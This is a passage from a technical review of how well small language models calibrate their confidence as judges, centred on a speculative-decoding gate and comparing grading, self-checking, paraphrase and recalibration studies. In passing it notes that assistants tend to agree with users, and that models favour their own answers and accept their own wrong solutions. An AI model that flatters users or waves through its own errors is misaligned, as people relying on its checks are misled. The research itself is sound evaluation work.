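| Direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse answers) | 0.117 | 0.785 |

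They report in their abstract that the last two methods made confidence less reliable, but in their results ECE fell with both, and AUROC fell only with preference optimisation. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy, which is plausible. The experiment shows that supervised training on the task can remove most of the overconfidence, but it can't show that reinforcement learning caused it, because by their account the released model had already gone through reinforcement learning.

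The released model's confidence was nearly always close to 0 or 1, so a threshold gives an engineer little control over such a model. On trivia questions, 25% of its answers had confidence below 0.1, and only 31% had confidence below 0.9. After supervised fine-tuning, those shares were 2% and 84%.

This suggests that the draft models' training, rather than the judging task, could explain the ConfSpec results. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models only to imitate a larger model's solutions, without reinforcement learning. Their probabilities may therefore be less extreme than those of other assistants their size, which would fit the large difference Liu and He found between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. Testing this would require running the same gate on draft models of equal size with different training.

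### Answers labelled as the model's own

A judge in a cascade may be less overconfident because it isn't assessing its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested this by showing a model a question with one of its four options and asking whether that option was correct. The option appeared either as the model's earlier reply or in the user's message. Assistants tend to agree with users, so the model might be more confident when the answer came from the user.

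Instead, labelling the option as the model's own raised the probability of "true" by 16 percentage points on average. It raised a stated percentage by 18 points and a rating in words, on a scale from "very low" to "very high", by 27. The direction was the same on mathematics word problems, on TruthfulQA, on questions without options and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Small models are less overconfident when they judge someone else's text, but they are still not well calibrated. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the average ECE of the token-based confidence from 0.288 to 0.190, which closed about half of the gap to the base models' 0.096. The three smallest models still had ECEs of 0.161 (Llama 3.1), 0.212 (Qwen3) and 0.403 (Gemma 3), and the change made almost no difference for Qwen3.

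The experiment changed only the label, since the models had not written any of the options. Real authorship seems to matter as well. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, found that models favour their own answers over other models', and that this preference can be stronger when the answers are wrong. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters checked their own and one another's solutions to nine kinds of problem. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely than weaker ones to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families.

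Any advantage in judging text that another model wrote applies only partly to ConfSpec. The draft model wrote one of the two steps it compares, and the target model came from the same family in both pairs that Liu and He tested. A shared family does less harm when the draft model judges equivalence than when it judges correctness. If both models add the discounts on the coat and get 105, their steps mean the same thing, so Yes is the right verdict even though the price is wrong. The risk is that the draft model makes a mistake the target doesn't share and may still accept its own version.

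### Two answers instead of five

Liu and He base their expectation mainly on the small number of possible answers. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiple-choice questions also restrict the answers, yet Shen's models were severely overconfident when choosing one letter from at most five. So were the post-trained models whose letter probabilities Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

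Two answers might still be better than five. The tests that Xie and colleagues used include yes-or-no questions about a passage and common-sense questions with five options:

| Model | Two answers: accuracy | ECE | Five answers: accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 83.9% | 0.154 | 69.7% | 0.295 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 84.4% | 0.149 | 78.2% | 0.196 |
| GLM-4, 9 billion | 88.3% | 0.037 | 81.8% | 0.025 |
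| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 86.5% | 0.129 | 78.7% | 0.200 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 89.1% | 0.100 | 85.1% | 0.124 |

Four of the five models had a lower ECE with two possible answers than with five, but they also made fewer mistakes. For the smaller Gemma model, accuracy plus ECE is 99% on both tests, so it was almost certain of nearly everything and was wrong less often on one of them. AUROC averaged 0.79 with two answers and 0.81 with five, so the shorter list didn't help the models recognise their errors. It lowers ECE mainly because a pure guess is right half the time instead of a fifth of the time, which leaves less room for confidence to exceed accuracy. The tests also differ in subject, and only one supplies a passage, so this comparison isn't conclusive.

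GLM-4 was well calibrated on both tests. Its accuracy was similar to that of the others, so the difference probably lies in its training.

### Having both texts in view

An equivalence judge doesn't have to remember facts, because everything it needs to compare is in the prompt. Xie and colleagues tested something similar by having models answer trivia questions with and without retrieved documents, then judge their own answers. With documents, average accuracy rose from 63% to 76% and the ECE fell from 0.279 to 0.168. The error rate and the ECE each fell by about two fifths. AUROC hardly changed, rising from 0.805 to 0.823, so there is little sign that the documents made the models better at noticing when they were wrong.

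The target's step is more useful than background documents because it gives the judge something to compare with. *Variation in Verification* tested fifteen models, most with 2 to 72 billion parameters, without giving them a reference answer. The models reasoned about a solution and then called it correct or incorrect, often after solving the problem themselves and comparing the results. On hard problems, their own answers were frequently wrong, which led them to reject correct solutions. Of the false rejections on these problems, 39.1% involved a wrong answer of the model's own.

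A reference from the target model removes that source of error, which seems to be the best reason to expect equivalence judgements to go better than other kinds of checking. But it should mainly reduce false rejections, which only waste time. In *Variation in Verification*, the ability to catch wrong solutions had no consistent relation to the difficulty of the problem and depended much more on which model had written the solution. A 72-billion-parameter checker rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 17% of those from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made obvious slips, while stronger ones carried an early mistake through an otherwise orderly argument.

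This should favour a system that checks text from a small draft model. The 105 in the coat example is an easy mistake to catch. However, a small model that has learned to imitate a strong one may write more fluently than it reasons, and its mistakes might then look more like a strong model's. The judge is also far smaller than the 72-billion-parameter checker.

Liu and He say that judging whether two steps are equivalent is usually easier than writing a step, and they cite *Variation in Verification*. That paper's experiments include no pairs of steps and don't measure confidence, so they can't support a claim about calibration on equivalence judgements.

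### Easy pairs and a high share of Yes

Many pairs of steps involve only routine arithmetic or a change of wording. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found that models, like people, are overconfident on hard tests and often underconfident on easy ones. The usual explanation is that confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. In one test, models guessed a person's age at death and estimated the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, their average confidence was 34% and their true chance of success was 10%. For twenty years, the figures were 81% and 92%.

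The smallest model in that study, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, had very similar average confidence on most of the tests. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, it averaged 89% confidence and 34% accuracy. On reading comprehension, it averaged 86% confidence and 84% accuracy. Those two averages were close because the questions were easy, but the individual confidence figures were still unreliable. The ECE was 0.12, so overconfidence at some levels had cancelled out underconfidence at others in the average.

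The same could happen with pairs of steps. Suppose 85% of pairs are easy, and a judge gets 98% of the easy pairs and 60% of the hard ones right. It gives every verdict a confidence of 0.95. Its overall accuracy is 92%, about three points below its confidence, so it looks well calibrated. But on the hard pairs it is overconfident by 35 points, and no confidence threshold can separate them from the easy ones. If half of the pairs are hard, overall accuracy falls to 79% and the gap grows to 16 points.

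This account doesn't fit ConfSpec very well, because the two draft models agreed with the target on only 56% and 71% of all pairs. Most pairs were not easy for the smaller model, though they may have looked easy to Liu and He.

A judge can also look calibrated because Yes is usually the right answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect verifiers, reports that language models used as verifiers tend to accept too much, with some exceptions. This tendency was strong in the experiment with labelled options, where only one of the four options was correct, so a model's confidence in them should have added up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found average totals of roughly 198% to 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own replies, and 135% to 243% when they came from the user.

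Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.65 on its own-labelled options. Since a quarter of the options were correct, its average probability for "true" must have been around 0.90. Such a model would look well calibrated only if the correct answer were Yes in about nine in ten cases. At the much lower pass rates that Fu and colleagues measured for draft steps, it would be overconfident, and more so on the harder problems.

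### Whether a competence range can be fixed in advance

Liu and He claim good calibration only "within their competence range", and one of their sources for this is a 2025 paper by Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues. But *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* describes judges and reward models (models trained to score answers) as noisy, often poorly calibrated and prone to accepting wrong answers. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 of them, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, to pick the best of many solutions, success rates differed by up to 37.5 points between verifiers. Their method turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote, then combines the votes. This worked better than the other ways of adjusting the scores that they tried, so the finer gradations of confidence seem to have added little.

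They also trained a model with only 400 million parameters to reproduce the combined verdicts, and it kept about 98% of the accuracy gain. They measured how well it picked solutions, not its calibration, and they trained and tested it on questions from the same set. Still, together with the supervised fine-tuning of Xie and colleagues, this result suggests that a small model can judge well after training on the particular judgement, training that ConfSpec's draft models did not have.

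"Competence range" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the results. If it means the cases where the model's confident verdicts are right, the claim is true by definition. If it means the cases where the model is confident, the claim is that confident verdicts are usually right, and the DeepSeek draft model's 81% accuracy supports that only loosely. The only boundary Liu and He apply is a confidence of 0.9.

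The range could instead consist of problems that the draft model can solve itself. *Variation in Verification* offers some support for this, since it found that checking accuracy on problems of medium difficulty rose almost in a straight line with a model's own solving ability. On hard mathematics problems, checking accuracy averaged over right and wrong solutions levelled off at about 65%, even for better solvers. But this definition would lose much of the original idea's appeal, which was that a small model can judge steps it could not reliably have written.

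A subject such as "science questions" is too broad a category for estimating a judge's error rate. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reanalysed eight judges from the collection of Saad-Falcon and colleagues on graduate-level science questions. The rates at which the judges accepted right and wrong answers both changed in the same direction with difficulty, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.65. A judge's average error rate on the whole set could therefore be misleading for both easy and hard questions.

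A usable range would depend only on what is known before the verdict, such as the subject, the draft model that wrote the step and the problem's estimated difficulty. *Variation in Verification* found similar trends with a difficulty estimate that required no correct answers, so such a range is feasible. An engineer could set the range first, have people label a fresh sample of pairs within it, and compare confidence with accuracy separately for Yes and No verdicts. This test could show the claim to be false, which is impossible if the engineer uses the results to define competence.

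## Evidence from other narrow judgements: grading, self-checking and paraphrase

Liu and He tested only one judgement, using labels from a larger model. Other researchers have tested small models on narrow judgements with labels from people or an answer key, and several report calibration and discrimination separately. If small models are well calibrated whenever a question has only a few possible answers, the models in these studies should be well calibrated too.

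### Grading students' explanations

The most complete test, Burleigh's *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), uses 1,200 conversations from Khan Academy, a non-profit that teaches school subjects online. In each conversation, a student who had answered a mathematics problem explained the answer to a chatbot. A grader reads the conversation and decides whether the student met a given criterion. Each problem has one or two criteria, which gives 2,100 yes-or-no decisions in total. Three expert raters judged each one, and their majority verdict is the reference label. A grader that always answered "not met" would be right 75% of the time.

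Burleigh tested a small commercial model from each of three laboratories. Each model wrote up to 25 words of reasoning, then its verdict, then a probability (from 0 to 100) that the verdict was right.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.4 nano | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.7% | 88.2% | 89.5% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 82% | 99% |
| ECE | 0.042 | 0.073 | 0.097 |
| AUROC | 0.857 | 0.757 | 0.678 |
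| Distinct confidence values | 13 | 36 | 3 |

Haiku is a clear example of a small model whose confidence is both well calibrated and informative, and Burleigh neither trained it for the task nor corrected its confidence figures. GPT-5.4 nano was underconfident by about six points, whereas small models are usually overconfident. Flash-Lite was overconfident, with an ECE of 0.097. That is barely better than the 0.105 it would have had by claiming certainty every time, since its ECE would then equal its error rate.

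All three models had the same prompt and similar accuracy, so the narrowness of the question can't explain the differences between them. The results also don't carry over directly to ConfSpec. The laboratories don't publish the sizes of these models, which may be well above the 1.5 billion parameters of the DeepSeek draft model. ConfSpec's judge also answers without reasoning first.

### What the confidence was worth in a cascade

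Burleigh then paired each small model with a larger one from the same laboratory and tried every threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 to find the cheapest cascade whose agreement with the raters, measured by Cohen's kappa, stayed within 0.02 of the larger model's. Kappa is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

| | Haiku, then Claude Opus 4.6 | Nano, then GPT-5.4 | Flash-Lite, then Gemini 3.1 Pro |
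|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Escalated | 7% | 47% | 13% |
| Kappa, small model alone | 0.783 | 0.677 | 0.740 |
| Kappa, cascade | 0.802 | 0.763 | 0.783 |
| Kappa, large model alone | 0.819 | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Cost saved against the large model | 76% | 49% | 81% |
| Median waiting time saved | 61% | 64% | 82% |

No threshold met the condition for the Gemini pair, so its column shows the best available. The figures support a milder conclusion than Burleigh's, which is that Flash-Lite's confidence can't identify the cases to escalate. Escalating 13% of decisions based on confidence closed 61% of the gap between Flash-Lite and Gemini Pro, whereas escalating the same share at random would close about 13%. Flash-Lite's kappa was 0.25 on the decisions it escalated and 0.83 on those it kept, so its three confidence values provided one good cutoff, but no second one to catch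 the errors that remained among the 87% of decisions with a confidence of at least 0.99.

Burleigh attributes the high escalation rate of the GPT pair to nano's underconfidence. That can't be the whole reason, because the procedure set the threshold by trial. If all of nano's confidence figures were six points higher, the best threshold would be 0.86 instead of 0.80, and the same 47% of decisions would go to GPT-5.4. Nano's weaker discrimination and the larger gap it had to close are more likely causes.

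The Claude cascade lost no detectable accuracy, but the data don't establish that escalation preserved Opus's advantage over Haiku. The 95% interval for the cascade's loss of kappa reaches 0.039, which is more than the whole gap of 0.036 between the two models. Haiku alone also agreed with the raters better than the GPT cascade did, and it cost $1.64 per thousand decisions compared with about $3.50, so choosing a better small model was worth more here than building a cascade around a worse one.

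The median also doesn't show how slow escalated decisions can be, since they have to wait for both models. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 10.5 seconds in the GPT cascade, compared with 11.2 seconds for GPT-5.4 alone.

### Decisions on which the raters disagreed

The raters were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on the other 213. On the split decisions, Haiku's ECE was 0.209 instead of 0.051 and its AUROC was 0.620 instead of 0.876. Flash-Lite did worse, with an ECE of 0.374 and an AUROC of 0.512, which is close to chance.

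The small models were less confident on these harder decisions. Haiku's average confidence fell from 91% to 83%, and across all decisions its confidence was lower where the raters had taken longer. But accuracy fell much further. The figures imply that all three models matched the majority on roughly 60% of the split decisions. The low accuracy is partly due to the label, since even the expert raters matched the majority only two thirds of the time when they split two to one. Even so, 83% confidence was too high for these decisions.

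Haiku's overall ECE of 0.042 is lower than its ECE on either the clear or the disputed decisions. It was underconfident on the clear decisions and overconfident on the disputed ones, so the errors partly cancelled when the two groups were pooled. The low overall ECE therefore depends on only a tenth of the decisions being disputed. If half were disputed, Haiku would be overconfident by about eight points on average. Burleigh used only criteria on which the raters agreed well, so the share of disputed cases could easily be higher elsewhere. Pairs of reasoning steps can also be ambiguous, for example when one step leaves unclear whether a price includes delivery.

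### Checking one's own answer

Phalod had five open models answer multiple-choice questions and then judge their own answers. In the first pass, each model picked the option with the highest average log-probability per token. The resulting probability of that option served as a baseline confidence. In the second pass, the model read the question and its own answer and gave a probability that the answer was true, using the pooled-token formula. Each cell below shows the AUROC, then the ECE in brackets.

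| Model | ARC-Challenge, first pass | ARC-Challenge, self-check | TruthfulQA, first pass | TruthfulQA, self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.555 (0.166) | 0.886 (0.239) | 0.593 (0.123) | 0.667 (0.351) |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.557 (0.119) | 0.765 (0.272) | 0.611 (0.075) | 0.548 (0.307) |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 0.547 (0.134) | 0.759 (0.064) | 0.590 (0.109) | 0.608 (0.073) |
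| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 8 billion | 0.511 (0.383) | 0.463 (0.339) | 0.614 (0.399) | 0.494 (0.340) |
| TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | 0.484 (0.080) | 0.525 (0.538) | 0.562 (0.040) | 0.363 (0.591) |

On ARC-Challenge science questions, a system that tolerates 10% errors could keep 46% of the bigger Qwen model's answers by using the self-check, but fewer than 1% by using the first-pass confidence. The self-check ranked the answers much better, but its confidence values were less well calibrated, with ECE rising from 0.166 to 0.239. A cut-off of 0.9 is therefore usable for this model only after someone has measured how accurate the answers above it are.

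Phi-2, which Microsoft released without the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, improved on both measures. This fits the finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that base models are much better calibrated, but Phi-2 is only one model.

TinyLlama's 0.363 on TruthfulQA is worse than chance. The model tended to give its wrong answers a higher probability of being true than its right ones, so a confidence threshold would tend to keep a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. A weak model may rate the popular misconceptions among the wrong options as more likely to be true than the facts.

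The 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model belongs to the same series as the draft model in ConfSpec, and its immediate True or False answers were no better than guesses. A Qwen model a fifth of its size did far better on science. This suggests that training, more than size, made ConfSpec's DeepSeek draft model a poor judge without the gate. But the 8-billion-parameter model also got only 28% of the science questions right, which is about chance, so the whole procedure may have suited it badly.

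Phalod's best result probably overstates how well a model can catch its own mistakes. The larger Qwen model got 60% of the science questions right, whereas Shen's version of it got 88% by naming a letter. Phalod's first pass compares the wording of options, and it evidently picked many answers that the model could reject when asked about them directly. The self-check was therefore closer to checking a weaker model's work. This is encouraging for a system in which one model checks another's drafts, but less so for one in which a model checks its own.

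A baseline that takes less compute also weakens the case for a second pass. Summing the first pass's log-probabilities instead of averaging them gives the larger Qwen model an AUROC of 0.753 on science and 0.742 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.667 for the self-check on TruthfulQA. The comparison isn't exact, because summing also changes which options the model picks.

Xie and colleagues asked models to judge, Yes or No, whether their own free-text answers were correct. Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters had an ECE of 0.069 on grade-school mathematics and 0.255 on trivia without documents. It was nevertheless better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones on trivia, with an AUROC of 0.829 against 0.773 on mathematics. The lower ECE on mathematics can be explained by the model's accuracy, which was 92.5% there and 54.2% on trivia. A model that called all its mathematics answers certainly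 correct would have had an ECE of 0.075.

### Two texts with the same meaning

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) trained BERT and RoBERTa to judge whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same. Both models had 110 million parameters, far fewer than any draft model in use today. RoBERTa was right on 91.1% of new pairs with an ECE of 0.023, and BERT on 90.3% with an ECE of 0.027. Even a simple network with 382,000 parameters, whose only general language training was in its ready-made word representations, reached 85.9% and 0.034. A very small model can evidently be well calibrated on semantic equivalence, provided it has learned that judgement from labelled pairs.

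RoBERTa was no longer well calibrated when it judged pairs of tweets. Its accuracy fell by only four points, to 86.7%, but its ECE rose to 0.096. Some of the increase may come from the labels, since the dataset counts two tweets as paraphrases if they share a link.

Desai and Durrett ran the same test on entailment, the question of whether one sentence follows from another. Entailment is related to paraphrase because two texts mean the same if each follows from the other. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.8% on unfamiliar kinds of text, but its ECE rose only from 0.019 to 0.036. A drop in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much calibration has worsened. Desai and Durrett report no AUROC for either task.

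Pairs with similar wording but different meanings are a harder test, like the false coat step that repeats the target's sentence almost word for word. PAWS is a set of such pairs, where one sentence might describe a flight from New York to Florida and the other a flight from Florida to New York. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, found that Jev, the cheap commercial model that returns only verdicts and probabilities, judged 85.0% of 8,000 PAWS pairs correctly. An engineer can't choose a threshold from accuracy alone, however. In another of their tests, where Jev had to detect messages that try to hijack a language model, its probabilities ranked the messages almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.982, but at a threshold of 0.5 it caught only half of the attacks.

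*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tests a judgement closer to the one ConfSpec needs, because its pairs are responses that language models wrote. It describes a classifier built on ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, and trained on 1,000 pairs that people had marked as equivalent or not. The classifier agreed with people on 78% of 100 further pairs, more than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and o1-mini did. With only 100 pairs, the 78% is uncertain by about eight points either way, and the comparison covers only accuracy.

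### Matching an answer to a reference

Researchers have also built models that compare a final answer with a reference answer, since exact string matching would reject 1/2 when the reference is 0.5. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such a verifier, *xVerify*, on answers from many language models. *CompassVerifier* (2025) uses a grading prompt that accepts equivalent formulas and gives a separate label to answers that are cut off. Like ConfSpec's judge, these verifiers receive both texts and only have to judge whether they match.

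The evidence here consists of verdicts without confidence scores, so it can be used to measure accuracy but not calibration. *VerifyBench* (2025) defines a verifier as a function that returns 1 or 0, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that answers YES or NO. Anyone running an open model like this Llama model could save the probability of the YES token with each verdict and compute an ECE from the labels already collected.

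*AutoVerifier* (2026) points out that two answers may count as equivalent under one scoring criterion but not another, for instance because one marker accepts a rounded number. People who label such pairs often don't state the criterion. A verifier that applies the wrong criterion will be wrong on every pair of that type and may be highly confident each time, so its confidence figures would not reveal the problem.

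### Cheap judges of rubrics and rules

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used Jev to decide whether chemistry answers and chatbot replies about health met given criteria. Jev's ECE against human labels was between 0.056 and 0.096. A similar 27-billion-parameter model from Perplexity had an ECE of 0.084 on chemistry and 0.148 on health, where it was overconfident in both directions. Jev's confidence was less useful for essays, dialogues and other texts that people had rated on a scale. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong verdicts was between 0.57 and 0.70 on six of seven such sets and 0.49 on the seventh.

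Rao and Callison-Burch also examined Jev's most confident errors on the scaled ratings, twelve from each set. Three language models from other companies repeated 96% of these errors, compared with about half expected if errors were independent. Reference labels from one of those models would therefore have hidden nearly all of these errors. ConfSpec's labels come from a target model in the same family as the draft model.

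Labels can also follow from a written rule, which removes most of the doubt about them. In *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), a program writes support tickets, suspicious emails and similar items, and derives each label from a stated policy. Jev, two versions of a 421-million-parameter model and three models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters judged these items. None was well calibrated across all the questions. Jev and the three larger open models were mostly underconfident, while the smallest was mostly overconfident on the questions it got wrong. Rewording the rule for a ticket's priority changed Jev's accuracy by up to 24 points.

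One of their tests removed the line that determined which of two priority levels a ticket should get. Both levels were then equally likely, so a well-calibrated model's confidence in either could not be much above 50%. Jev's average confidence in its first choice was still 89%. On most of the ordinary questions, Jev's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones better than any other model's did, so good discrimination on cases that have an answer doesn't guarantee that confidence will fall when information is missing. A draft model could have the same problem whenever the meaning of a step depends on what comes later.

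A judge can have a very low ECE and still barely distinguish true claims from false ones. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested whether Qwen3-8B could tell if one variable directly causes another. In one set of variables, the model's stated confidence after reasoning had an ECE of 0.013 but an AUROC of only 0.554, where 0.5 is chance. When the prompt gave just the variables' names and asked for no reasoning, the ECE was 0.611. Direct causes are rare among all possible pairs, so a model can look well calibrated by giving almost every link a low probability.

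### What the results depend on

The table compares these judgements with ConfSpec's. For the self-checks, accuracy is the share of answers that were right. An asterisk marks an AUROC that measures how well the probability ranks right answers above wrong ones, or met criteria above unmet ones. The other AUROCs measure how well confidence ranks right verdicts above wrong ones, which is usually harder.

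| Task | Model | Signal | Labels from | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning, reasoning steps (ConfSpec) | DeepSeek, 1.5 billion | Answer token | Target model | 56% | Not given | Not given |
| Same meaning, Quora questions (Desai and Durrett) | RoBERTa, trained on the task | Class probability | Quora | 91.1% | 0.023 | Not given |
| Same meaning, tweets (Desai and Durrett) | The same | Class probability | Shared links | 86.7% | 0.096 | Not given |
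| Rubric, mathematics (Burleigh) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Stated number | Three raters | 91.7% | 0.042 | 0.857 |
| Rubric, mathematics (Burleigh) | GPT-5.4 nano | Stated number | Three raters | 88.2% | 0.073 | 0.757 |
| Rubric, mathematics (Burleigh) | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Stated number | Three raters | 89.5% | 0.097 | 0.678 |
| Rubrics, chemistry and health (Rao and Callison-Burch) | Jev | Built-in probability | People | 77–81% | 0.056–0.096 | 0.80–0.86* |
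| Document supports claim (Do Rosario and Atef) | Jev | Built-in probability | People | 79.8% | 0.099 | 0.722 |
| Own answer, mathematics (Xie and colleagues) | Qwen3, 4 billion | Answer token | Answer key | 92.5% | 0.069 | 0.773* |
| Own answer, science (Phalod) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Answer token | Answer key | 60.2% | 0.239 | 0.886* |
| Own answer, misconceptions (Phalod) | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Answer token | Answer key | 52.9% | 0.351 | 0.667* |
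| Own answer, misconceptions (Phalod) | TinyLlama, 1.1 billion | Answer token | Answer key | 26.5% | 0.591 | 0.363* |

Among the general models, ECE rises almost in step with the error rate, from between 0.04 and 0.10 where a model errs on about a tenth of the cases to 0.59 where it errs on nearly three quarters. Much of the apparently good calibration on narrow judgements therefore reflects how easy the judgement was for the model. It is fairer to compare each ECE with the error rate, which is the ECE a model would get if it always reported 100% confidence. Haiku's ECE is about half its error rate, and so is Jev's on support for claims. For Flash-Lite and the Qwen3 model, the ECE is more than nine tenths of the error rate, so their confidence figures are little better than a constant 100%.

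RoBERTa's ECE on the Quora pairs is about a quarter of its error rate, and the network with 382,000 parameters does equally well. Training on the judgement seems to matter far more than size, at least when the test pairs resemble the training pairs. On tweets, RoBERTa's ECE rises to nearly three quarters of its error rate.

Discrimination follows a different pattern. The highest AUROC in the table belongs to a model that was wrong on 40% of the questions, and the same model did much worse when the wrong answers were popular misconceptions. Discrimination seems to depend on whether the model can recognise the errors as wrong, and an engineer can find that out only by testing it on the kind of errors it will judge in use.

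## Correcting a small model's confidence, and whether the correction carries over

A model that assigns 0.9 confidence to verdicts that are right 70% of the time can still be useful, because an engineer can read its 0.9 as 0.7. Recalibration does this with a rule that turns raw confidence into corrected confidence, fitted to a few hundred verdicts with reference labels. Training the model until its raw confidence improves takes more resources. Either correction is learned from one set of cases and has to work on another.

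### Three correction maps

Shen tried the three standard rules, or maps, on the stated confidence of eleven small models. Two of the maps work on the log-odds of the confidence c:

```
L = ln(c / (1 − c))

Temperature scaling:  corrected c = 1 / (1 + e^(−L/T))
Platt scaling:        corrected c = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a×L + b)))
```

A raw confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.197. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single positive number T, so T = 2 gives 1.099 and a corrected confidence of 0.75. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by a slope a and adds a bias b, so a = 0.5 and b = −1.5 give −0.401 and a corrected confidence of 0.40. The engineer chooses T, or a and b, to best fit the labelled verdicts.

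Isotonic regression fits the best non-decreasing step function to the labelled verdicts, instead of using a formula of this kind. Suppose a model gave 20 verdicts a confidence of 0.80, and 12 were right. It gave 40 verdicts 0.90, and 20 were right, and another 40 verdicts 0.95, and 32 were right. Accuracy falls from 60% to 50% between 0.80 and 0.90, but the step function can't decrease, so the method merges those two groups. Together they have 32 right out of 60, so both 0.80 and 0.90 become 0.53. The 0.95 becomes 0.80, the accuracy of its own group.

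### What a map cannot change

A strictly increasing map, which gives higher raw confidences higher corrected values, leaves AUROC unchanged because it keeps the verdicts in the same order. Shen proved that it also leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. If the map turns 0.90 into 0.75, for example, every verdict with a raw confidence of at least 0.90 gets at least 0.75, and every other verdict gets less. A threshold of 0.75 on the corrected scale then keeps the same verdicts as a threshold of 0.90 on the raw scale, so coverage and errors are the same. This holds for every threshold, so the curve doesn't change.

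Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing. Platt scaling is too if its slope is positive, as it was in all 22 of Shen's combinations of model and test. A negative slope would reverse the ranking, which would have helped TinyLlama in Phalod's test, where wrong answers tended to get higher confidence. Isotonic regression can lose information because it merges values. In Shen's data it reduced the number of distinct confidence values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3, and in the worst cases to one, so that no threshold could separate the answers.

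A map can therefore make a very bad confidence figure accurate without making it useful. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters got 25.5% of the ARC science questions right, with an ECE of 0.687. Platt scaling cut the ECE to 0.030, but the model's AUROC was 0.516. Well-calibrated confidence that ranks answers this poorly has to be nearly constant, so the corrected figure must have been close to 0.25 for almost every answer, and a cascade with a threshold of 0.9 would escalate everything.

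### Where temperature scaling fails

On the same answers, temperature scaling reduced the ECE only to 0.262, and Shen also proved why. If c is above 0.5, its log-odds are positive, and dividing them by any positive T leaves them positive, so the corrected confidence stays above 0.5. At T = 100, a confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.505, close to the limit of 0.5. If the model is right less than half the time, its average confidence must still exceed its accuracy by more than 0.5 minus that accuracy, and the ECE is at least as large as this gap.

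| Model and test | Accuracy | Raw ECE | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, ARC | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion, ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.014 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

For the Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, the floor is 0.5 − 0.224 = 0.276, and temperature scaling reached 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations, the best temperature was 100, the highest Shen allowed. Five of these ended within one point of the floor and the other three within about three points. Platt scaling has no such floor, because its bias can push the log-odds below zero.

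For models that are right more often than not, the choice of method matters less. Temperature scaling had a slightly lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations. Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration every time, but both slightly worsened the 14-billion-parameter model's calibration on ARC. Its raw confidence was already well calibrated, and a correction fitted to 200 labelled questions also fits some of their noise.

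### Correcting a lean towards Yes

Shen's maps work on the confidence in the chosen answer, whichever answer that is. A yes-or-no judge offers something more, because z, the log-odds of Yes, has a sign that shows which answer the judge chose. If a lean towards Yes has raised every z by 1, adding a bias of −1 corrects it:

| Verdict | z | Raw confidence | z − 1 | Corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
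| Yes | +2.0 | 0.88 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| No | −1.5 | 0.82 | −2.5 | 0.92 |

The correction reverses the order of confidence, so the No is now the more confident verdict. With a threshold of 0.9, both cases went to the larger model before the correction, but now the small model's No can stand. This is consistent with the proof, because the map is strictly increasing in the probability of Yes and the Yes case still has the higher probability of Yes. But confidence in a verdict depends on how far z is from zero, and the bias moves the zero point. So on yes-or-no judgements, a simple correction can improve discrimination between right and wrong verdicts, or worsen it if the bias is wrong.

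The bias has the same effect as setting separate thresholds for Yes and No. To reach a corrected confidence of 0.9, a Yes now needs a raw confidence of 0.96, while a No needs only 0.77. The bias also changes some verdicts, such as turning a Yes with z = 0.5 into a No, so accuracy can rise as well.

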